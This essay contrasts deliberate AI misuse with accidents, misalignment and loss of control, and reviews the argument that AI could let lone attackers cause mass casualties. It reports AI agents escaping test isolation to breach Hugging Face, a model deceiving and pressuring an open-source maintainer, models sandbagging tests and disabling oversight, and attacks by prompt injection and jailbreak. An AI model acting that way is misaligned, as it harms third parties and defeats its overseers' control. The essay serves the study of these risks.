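# Catastrophic misuse of AI: how it differs from loss of control, and why biology and cyber come first

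## What catastrophic misuse is

Suppose a man who wants to kill strangers asks an AI model how to grow and spread a dangerous bacterium, and the model gives him instructions that work. Now suppose a hospital tells an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to free up storage space, and the agent deletes the patients' records, which nobody at the hospital wanted. Both are harms from AI, but they call for different remedies. The hospital's agent failed at its job, while the first model did what its user asked, and the harm began with his intent to kill.

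Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person or a group, to cause very great harm. Many researchers call deliberate harm of any size "malicious use". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, defines malicious use as using something "to intentionally cause harm". It separates this from malfunctions, which include loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

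Catastrophic misuse requires a person who intends harm, a model capable enough to help, access to that model, and harm large enough to count as catastrophic. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer used it to run an agent named ChaosGPT with the aim of "destroying humanity". The developer had access to the model and, joking or not, had supplied the intent. According to the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons, recruited other AIs and wrote tweets to influence people, but it wasn't capable enough to carry out its goals.

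### Who might intend it

A bad actor is the person, group or state that intends the harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), draft guidance for AI developers from the US standards agency NIST, treats the danger as partly a product of what malicious actors want, what resources they have, what constrains them and how well society defends itself. It advises developers to describe each threat as a combination of an actor, a capability and a task. For example, a developer can investigate whether a small group without a trained biologist might use the model to troubleshoot a failed culture, whereas "terrorists might use AI" is too vague to test.

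A lone individual usually has time but no laboratory, little money and perhaps no training, so he would mostly want expertise from a model. He also has no accomplices who might inform on him. A terrorist group may have funds, members and somewhere to work, but it still has to find technically skilled people who share its cause, and a good enough model could replace some of them.

Criminals mostly want money, and killing large numbers of people doesn't earn them any. They are more likely to cause a catastrophe through extortion that does more damage than they intended, such as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) spreading through a network of hospitals. Bengio and colleagues report that underground marketplaces now sell packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to buyers with modest skills.

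States have laboratories, scientists and budgets. The Center for AI Safety counts at least 15 countries that developed biological weapons programs in the twentieth century without modern AI, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Hackers linked to governments already use AI models to analyze published software flaws and write code for hacking tools. But a state also has cities and an economy that others can attack in retaliation, which gives it reasons for restraint that a suicidal individual lacks.

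An insider's legitimate access to something dangerous can matter more than money or the number of people involved. An engineer at an AI company might copy a model's files or tamper with its training so that it behaves differently on some hidden cue. Nobody has established how feasible such tampering is in practice, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether ordinary security measures would prevent it.

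### What a capable model adds

How much a model matters to any of these people depends on its uplift, meaning how much better they do at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools they already have. To measure uplift, researchers give one group of volunteers the internet and another group the internet plus a model, then compare how well they do the same task. Helping volunteers make a real pathogen would be dangerous and might violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so the task is often a harmless stand-in, such as culturing a low-risk bacterium. If 10 of 50 novices succeed with the internet alone and 20 of 50 succeed with the internet and the model, the model has doubled the success rate for novices. It may have done nothing for a trained microbiologist, who would have succeeded anyway.

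A model can therefore have knowledge without providing uplift, as when it recites a textbook the user already owns. Lack of expertise is also only one of the obstacles a bad actor faces. An attack may need physical infrastructure or a means of distribution, and NIST warns that existing defenses, such as controls on dangerous materials, may affect the real-world risk more than the model does.

Most of the abilities that worry people are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. In 2022 researchers took an AI system built to steer medical chemists away from toxic molecules and reversed it so that it looked for them. Within a few hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. These were only designs, which someone would still have had to make, but the change to the system was trivial. In software security, the skill that lets a company find and repair a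 flaw in its own program also lets a thief find the flaw and break in. A developer who removes such a skill from a model also takes it away from chemists and security engineers.

Developers therefore try to set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards. OpenAI classes a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the company's threshold for knowledge relevant to weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show this, so it released the model under the stricter protections.

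### Getting access, and what stands in the way

Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm. The most familiar is training the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Many developers add a classifier, an automated system that labels a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless. If someone asks how to turn anthrax into a weapon, the classifier can flag the question and the system can block the answer before the user sees it. Developers can also limit access, which is a blunter safeguard. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its tool for designing proteins.

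Dual-use questions are hard for a classifier because it works on text and has no direct evidence of motive. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to a biological attack. That user could be a student, a public health official or an attacker.

Safeguards can fail, and people can get around them. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says terrorists or rogue states are less likely to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction than large companies and governments like those of the United States and China are. It also lists ways terrorists or rogue states might get it anyway. One is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get an answer to a refused request by presenting it as research for a thriller.

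Another way is to steal the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. A thief who copied them could remove the safeguards and run the model. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of this kind. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that AI data centers may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

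Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, because its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download the model and run it without the developer seeing how they use it. This has benefits. A university can study the model closely, a clinic can use it without sending patient data to another company, and people can adapt it to languages that the big developers neglect. But users can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests, and the developer can't recall the copies.

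### How large the harm must be

People who write about catastrophe disagree on how much harm counts as one. California's legislature set a numerical threshold in Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first U.S. law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

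The full wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. A catastrophic risk, under the act, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

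- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition is not quite a definition of catastrophic misuse. Help with a weapon is nearly always misuse, since the model must be helping someone. Evading control is loss of control. Unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes could be either, because a person might direct an agent at a target and leave it unsupervised, or the agent might begin an attack that nobody wanted. On a plain reading, the definition also misses a hacker who directs an AI system through every step of an attack, because a human is supervising. Most people would call that misuse, and would call it catastrophic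 if it shut down a power grid.

The legislature also excluded information from a model if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model, which amounts to a rough legal test for uplift. It also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software unless the model contributed materially.

The act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

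Other definitions set a much higher threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, defined catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. Its financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a further framework explaining how its practices align with the California act and with European rules. 80,000 Hours focuses on weapons that could end human life altogether. California's figures are best read as a floor, since "catastrophic" can mean anything from an attack with 51 casualties to extinction. Evidence that AI makes such an attack more likely is not yet evidence that it makes extinction more likely.

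### Fraud, deepfakes and other everyday misuse

Most deliberate misuse of AI falls far below that floor. Scammers clone the voice of a relative or an executive and ask for money, and some companies have lost millions this way. People also make deepfakes, which are AI-generated recordings or images of things that never happened. By one estimate, 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Bengio and colleagues, who collect these figures, caution that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to report them.

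These harms already affect a great many people, and they matter no less than catastrophic ones. They are a separate subject because the damage is spread across many small incidents. Thousands of unconnected frauds would not count as a catastrophe under California's act, however much money they took, because its definition covers only single incidents. The boundary can still be thin, since code similar to the ransomware on a dentist's computer could cause a catastrophe in a national payment system.

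Criminal and catastrophic misuse also need different responses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists "misuse and criminal risks" separately from "catastrophic and existential risks", though its catastrophic category focuses more on loss of control and covers misuse mainly through the spread of dangerous capabilities. Criminal misuse has already caused tangible harm, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. For frequent, fast-spreading harms, the conference's experts prioritize quick response and containment. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to set thresholds in advance and test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

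## How misuse differs from accident and loss of control

By 2019 it was common to divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone does harm with a system that works, and accidents, where a system goes wrong although nobody meant any harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. For example, making a deepfake to disrupt an election is misuse, while a self-driving car hitting someone because it misread the road is an accident.

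Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the categories of misuse and accident leave out structural causes, where the danger comes more from the incentives around people than from any one person. One of their examples is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

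### Four classifications

A later paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), keeps these three kinds of cause but splits accidents in two. It uses "malicious use" for deliberate harm and "AI race" for the competition that pushes companies and armies to cut corners. Accidents are divided into organizational risks and rogue AIs. Organizational risks come from the people who build and run AI, for example a company that neglects security and lets a dangerous model leak. Rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control, perhaps because the systems pursue a flawed goal to an extreme.

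Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, split accidents differently in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). For them, a mistake is harm that an AI system causes without knowing it, and misalignment is harm that it causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. A system counts as knowing, whether or not it is conscious, if the reason for the harm lay in the model or its training, where an investigator could in principle find it. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason lies outside the model, so the joke is a mistake. If an assistant praises a weak argument because the user said he liked it, the reason lies in training that rewarded agreement, so the praise is misalignment.

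Bengio and colleagues group unreliable behavior and loss of control together as malfunctions. They use "systemic risks" for harm from the widespread use of AI across society, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking. The term can be confusing because the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which can include harm from misuse.

| | People do harm on purpose | The system does what nobody wanted | No single person or system is at fault |
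|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organizational risks; rogue AIs | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistakes; misalignment | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Systemic risks |

The columns match only roughly. Hendrycks and colleagues list model theft among organizational failures, for example, although the thief acts on purpose. Shah and colleagues group risks with similar remedies into areas, and say that these areas overlap and leave some risks out.

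### Whose intention the harm carries out

All of these researchers distinguish misuse in much the same way, by asking whose intention the harm carries out. The same regional blackout could fall into any of four categories. If a hacker told a model to attack the grid, the blackout carries out his intention and is misuse. If an agent running the grid burned out a transmission line because nobody had told it that the line needed maintenance, nobody intended the blackout and it is a mistake. If the agent hid the state of the line from the operators because it had been rewarded in training for reporting no faults, the blackout is a result of misalignment. If rival power companies all handed their grids to untested agents for fear of falling behind, the cause is structural.

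Misuse differs from accident and loss of control in that a person intends the harm, so identifying it doesn't require a view on whether an AI can intend things. Telling a mistake from misalignment takes more work, because someone has to examine the model.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the user acts against the developer's wishes, which makes sense for a company deciding what to block. Read strictly, though, this condition excludes a government that builds its own model to design a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues also count harm that governments and companies inflict on people under their power, such as using AI to watch a population and crush dissent, and the test of intention covers such harm too. The developer's safeguards don't help when the developer is the bad actor.

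Loss of control is a condition that misuse can cause, but it can also arise without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it. Only unintended loss of control contrasts with misuse.

### What the cause changes

A company that guards against misuse faces people who adapt. A user whom a model refuses may rephrase the request, split it into smaller steps or try another model. These people also have something to lose, and Shah and colleagues point out that societies already have police, courts and intelligence services for deliberate harm, which work by stopping attackers and by making attacks unattractive to most people.

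The threat of prison does not deter a misaligned model as it can a human attacker. Shah and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee with a key to the building who may not be loyal. For mistakes, which involve no opponent, they recommend ordinary safety engineering: testing, gradual rollout, and a separate check on each action before it takes effect. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, partly because defenses that work against an attacker should also work against mistakes.

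Evidence of misuse and evidence of misalignment also lie in different places. Shah and colleagues argue that a developer can look for misalignment by examining the model alone, at least for a given input, because the fault lies in how people specified and trained it. Examining the model alone doesn't reveal misuse, since a student and an attacker may get the same correct answer. The developer has to look at how people are using the model, which is why companies monitor their users.

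Before release, a developer's staff can try to misuse the model on harmless stand-in tasks. If they fail, an outsider probably would too. But an outsider may put in far more effort, so Shah and colleagues would give the staff advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

Testing for misalignment is harder, because a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. This also weakens the evidence on misuse, because a developer who concludes that a model can't help anyone build a weapon is assuming that the tests revealed everything it can do.

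Developers counter misuse mainly with trained refusals, classifiers, access limits and protection of the model's weights, backed by law enforcement. For misalignment, they try to give better feedback in training, test the result, restrict what an agent can access and contain it in case the training failed. Security then has to stop the agent from getting out as well as thieves from getting in. Some measures help with both problems. For example, an alarm that detects an agent attacking a bank's servers is useful whether a person directed the attack or the agent started it on its own.

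Zwetsloot and Dafoe locate the point of intervention by asking whose behavior one would want to change. Someone worried about misuse would look to the malicious person's motives, incentives or access. Someone worried about accidents would look to the engineer's patience, competence or caution. For structural risks, changing one person may do little, and they think the answer is more often regulation or an agreement that binds all the competitors. An outsider can't misuse a model until he has it, so the developer can still withhold it, whereas a misaligned agent can do damage while it is still in the laboratory.

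### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a public set of hacking exercises, to test how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises.

Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation". But OpenAI asked for hacking only within an exercise, and nobody there wanted a break-in at another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Judged by intention, the breach was not misuse.

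The break-in wasn't a simple mistake either, because the agents had the information that made it wrong. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party, perhaps outside the intended scope, and the agents carried on. Others declined to take part, and one of those described the hacking as clearly unethical. OpenAI calls this misalignment, and the label fits. Still, the aim was narrow. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's early explanation that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. OpenAI later found that the effort had not raised their scores.

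"Misalignment" implies that the fault was in the models, but by OpenAI's own account much of it was the company's. Its staff had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what had been happening. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to its customers' models and without its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold under the settings that ChatGPT uses. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this an organizational risk, and OpenAI was plainly the party that could have prevented the harm. Vetting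 users would not have helped, because there was no outside user.

Whether this was loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. The agents acted outside human direction for more than a week, but OpenAI began stopping the tests after an alert led its staff to them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. They judged that AI systems lacked the abilities such a scenario would need, but their evidence ends before December 2025. OpenAI now says its models are reaching a level that could allow real loss of control.

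Whether the intrusion was misuse or loss of control made little difference to the victim, Hugging Face. When it announced the intrusion on July 16, it already knew that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried it out. OpenAI didn't connect the agents to its own tests until July 20, so Hugging Face had to shut them out without knowing whether a criminal had sent them.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

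A week later something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what the models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

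The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's finding that models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, according to the institute's statement in Pinsent Masons, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who spotted the code and refused it. The institute knows of no real-world harm, but it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person.

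Nobody at the institute intended this, so it was not misuse. Whether it was a mistake or misalignment depends on whether the agent had enough information to tell that the maintainer was a real outsider. The agent was working on the open internet and invented people to mislead someone, which is hard to do by mistake and so suggests misalignment. But an agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise might have done the same, so this classification is less certain than in the Hugging Face case.

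Another set of incidents is harder to classify. Anthropic found four cases in which its models accidentally had access to the open internet during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. To the extent that Claude acted on that false information, the harm belongs under mistakes. The people who set up the test could have prevented it by checking the connection. If there were clear signs that the targets were real and Claude continued anyway, some of the harm belongs under misalignment.

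Calling the UK case misalignment leaves out that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's, they did not have to escape anything. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents caused by different failures, and that what the incidents had in common was a lack of monitoring. The institute could have prevented the harm by watching the tests as they ran. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it is now building real-time monitoring and finer network controls into its tests. The maintainer prevented the worst of the harm by reading the code before accepting it, and would have been just as right to refuse the same code from a human criminal.

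Both sets of testers were trying to find out how much their models could help an attacker, so they had to loosen the models' usual safeguards. As a result, a test for misuse exposed strangers to harm from the models' own actions. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute said after its incident that harm can come from agents exceeding their authorized scope as well as from people deliberately misusing models.

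### Cases with more than one cause

Hendrycks and colleagues count deliberately releasing an agent to run unsupervised as malicious use. Their example is ChaosGPT, whose creator told it to destroy humanity. If a more capable version escaped its creator's control, the result would be both misuse and loss of control, because a person intended the harm and nobody could stop it. Calling it misuse alone might suggest that the police could end it by arresting the creator, but the agent would keep running.

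A person who releases an AI agent might have a motive other than malice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people who think AIs are humanity's rightful successors, and others who may grow attached to a chatbot and want to set it free. If someone released an agent out of affection and it then killed people, he would have intended the release but not the deaths. That would certainly be reckless, but by the test of intention it wouldn't be misuse. Whether or not it counts as misuse, the developer could have prevented it by limiting access or protecting the model's weights. After the release, the companies that rent out computing power would have the best chance of stopping the agent, because they could refuse to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues want the law to hold those companies liable if they don't take reasonable steps.

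A hijacked agent mixes the categories in a different way. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its email, and a thief sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the customer files. If the agent obeys, the thief intended the harm, so the case fits misuse. Shah and colleagues define misuse by what the user does, and the thief is not the user, but they liken their definition to an older one that includes people who compromise somebody else's AI system.

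Calling this theft misuse hides the agent's own failure, which was to treat a stranger's text as an order from its owner. Looking for users with bad intentions would turn up nothing, because the account belongs to the victim. The developer could have prevented the theft by training the agent to distrust unauthorized instructions, and the company could have prevented it by not giving an email assistant access to the customer files. The same weakness appeared without a thief when an agent that had held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems ran it after another agent told it to. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust such instructions.

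Careless instructions are probably the most ordinary of these cases. Suppose a trader gives an agent access to his accounts and tells it to make as much money as it can by Friday. The agent spreads a false rumor about a bank, and the rumor starts a run that costs savers billions. The trader neither asked for a bank run nor expected one. This is an accident by the test of intention, or more exactly misalignment if the agent could have worked out that he would object.

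But calling the harm an accident makes the trader sound unlucky, when he was careless with a powerful system. Bengio and colleagues describe a small laboratory version of such a case, in which models ordered to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe might well count the trader's conduct as misuse, since their definition includes unethical use generally. He could have prevented the harm with a narrower instruction, and his broker could have prevented it with tighter limits on what the agent could do. The developer could have trained the agent to stop and ask. Hendrycks and colleagues would go further and have AI systems refuse open-ended requests such as "make as much money as possible" until research shows that such requests are safe to accept.

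### A sharp line or a scale

Harms involving AI vary along two dimensions. The first is how far a person wanted the harm, from malice through recklessness and carelessness to bad luck. The second is how much of the harmful work the AI system did without direction. Criminals who pick the targets and leave the rest to largely autonomous agents are still committing misuse, because they want the harm even though the AI does most of the work. It is usually not worth arguing over whether a mixed case is "really" misuse or an accident. For such cases, Shah and colleagues advise starting with the remedies for every cause involved, which seems right.

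Only misuse involves a person who wants the harm and will try again, and in that respect the division is still clear enough to act on. After an attack by a bad actor, investigators look for what else he has done and try to stop him. After a model has misbehaved unprompted, they have to check where else the same model may have done it. The UK institute did this by searching about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behavior, and Anthropic ran a much larger search of its own.

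The division also matters when a developer decides what to spend money on. A company that only vetted its customers would have missed everything that happened in July 2026, while one that only made its models faithful to their users would still be helping the poisoner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its own before long, and warns that people may then deliberately use them for attacks.

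## The argument that misuse by small groups is a danger of its own

The worry that a handful of people could use widely available technology to kill on the scale of an army is older than today's AI models. Joy (2000) described it in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, published while he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. He wrote that building a nuclear weapon had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons programs had tended to be large operations. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need no rare materials or large facilities, so that knowledge alone would be enough. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". An engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can also copy itself, so the number of deaths would no longer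 depend on how much the attacker could build.

Joy had a skilled attacker in mind. He cited Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous lines of research altogether.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes up Joy's worry but thinks relinquishment is too pessimistic an answer. Unlike Joy, he most fears an attacker with no scientific training who gets the necessary skill from an AI.

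### Motive and ability

Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. Amodei writes that a disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. The people who could release a plague are mostly molecular biologists with doctorates, disciplined habits and promising careers, and very few of them would give up everything they have to kill strangers. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated, so someone with one is less likely than average to have the other.

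Amodei thinks AI could break this correlation. He imagines a model that guides an ordinary person through a technical project over weeks or months and helps him work out what went wrong, much as technical support helps a customer who doesn't understand computers. The loner, who already has the motive, would then have a virologist's ability too. Amodei considers biology the most frightening case, but he applies the argument to any field where causing great destruction now requires a lot of skill.

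Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is awkward for his argument. He answers that this is to be expected if attacks are difficult, because only able people succeed. He predicts that if attacks became easy, many people with less ability would start committing them, as they already do with school shootings. The answer is consistent, but it also means that nobody can work out from the record of successful attackers how many other people wanted to attack but could not.

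Misuse by small groups doesn't require an AI system to misbehave. Amodei asks readers to suppose that the control problem has been solved and that AI systems do whatever humans want, like a country of mercenaries. A system that perfectly obeyed its user would still help one who wanted to commit a massacre. A model could instead follow its developer's rule against such requests, but users can get around that rule with jailbreaks or open-weight models. So someone who finds loss of control far-fetched can still accept this argument, and a complete solution to misalignment would not remove the danger.

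Amodei also explains why he worries about small actors when the danger is destruction and about large ones when it is a seizure of power. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the strongest actors deserve the most attention. But where attack is much easier than defense, even a weak actor can succeed at destruction, and there are far more weak actors than strong ones.

### What past attackers show

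Motive and ability do sometimes occur together, and Amodei names three cases. One is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician who lived as a recluse in Montana. According to the FBI, he mailed or delivered bombs over 17 years, killing three people and injuring 24. Joy, whose friend David Gelernter was badly injured by one of the bombs, wrote: "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

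Kaczynski shows that one man can keep up a lethal project for years while the police hunt for him. He is weaker evidence that such a man would choose mass killing, since most of his bombs threatened only a few people at a time. At least one threatened many more. In 1979, according to EBSCO, he put a bomb in the hold of an American Airlines flight from Chicago to Washington, but a defective timer kept it from exploding. He also opposed modern technology, which makes him an odd example of someone who would have turned to an AI for help.

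In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax to two US senators and several news organizations. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that five people died, 17 fell ill, and 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. It concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army research institute, acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) found that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI responded, in a Department of Justice statement, that the investigation as a whole had settled the question.

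If Ivins did it, someone with a respectable career can have the motive. But he already had the skill and the laboratory, so the case is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model's help. It also isn't clear that he wanted to kill many people. The first letters told the recipients to take penicillin, and the department's account of his motive begins with his life's work, which appeared to be heading for failure. The 22 victims are also fewer than the 50 in California's definition of a catastrophe.

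Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted mass death. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax under Seiichi Endo, who had done doctoral studies in virology (Bleek, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but the leader was Shoko Asahara.) From 1990 its members sprayed large quantities of what they had made around Tokyo. No one is known to have fallen ill, not even the members who exposed themselves by accident. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people by Amodei's count. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) puts the deaths at 13 and quotes a figure of 6,252 injured.

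Amodei reads the biological failure as a lack of expertise that AI could now supply. Bleek's account suggests this is too simple. The cult apparently never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and he thinks that if it had, several other difficulties would probably have stopped it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) reports that when the study came out, Danzig said a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". That counts against Joy's view that knowledge alone is enough. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) had already concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people allege. Asahara even decided that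 American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The Aum case supports Amodei on one point more than he mentions. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's leaders did the key work themselves, which helped keep it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. A capable model could have eased that problem. It would have helped less with another weakness they identified, which was that the cult's hierarchy put people with poor judgment in charge of the programs.

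Aum was also persistent. After police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, it expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, but it started again two years later. Danzig and colleagues warn that a group's failures may be a sign of what it will eventually manage to do, more than a reason for comfort.

### A worked example

The argument depends on how a few quantities multiply. This example illustrates that with invented numbers, not estimates.

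Suppose that 10,000 people a year want to kill on a huge scale, that 1 in 100,000 of them has the ability to make a serious attempt, and that 1 in 100 serious attempts succeeds. Assume for now that everyone with both motive and ability tries. The expected number of successful attacks a year is 10,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 0.001, or one every thousand years on average. If AI raises the share with the ability to 1 in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The chance of at least one attack in a given decade rises from about 1% to about 63%.

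| Invented case | People with the motive | Share with the ability | Share of attempts that succeed | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| AI raises ability | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| AI raises ability, but half as many people have the motive | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |
| AI raises ability, but the new attackers are clumsier | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
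| Before AI, with motive and ability negatively correlated | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| Negative correlation, and AI multiplies everyone's chances by 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Negative correlation, and AI brings everyone to the same level | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. Ability matters most only because AI might plausibly change it a hundredfold within a few years. The number of people who want a massacre seems unlikely to grow that fast.

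In the rows with a negative correlation, people with the motive are ten times less likely than others to have the ability, so the expected number of attacks starts lower, at 0.0001 a year. If an AI model multiplies everyone's chances by the same amount, the disciplined biologist is still more likely than the loner to have the ability, and some of this protection survives. If it brings both to the same level, the protection disappears and the expected number of attacks rises a thousandfold. Amodei predicts something close to the second case, but his argument is much weaker if using a model well also takes patience and judgment.

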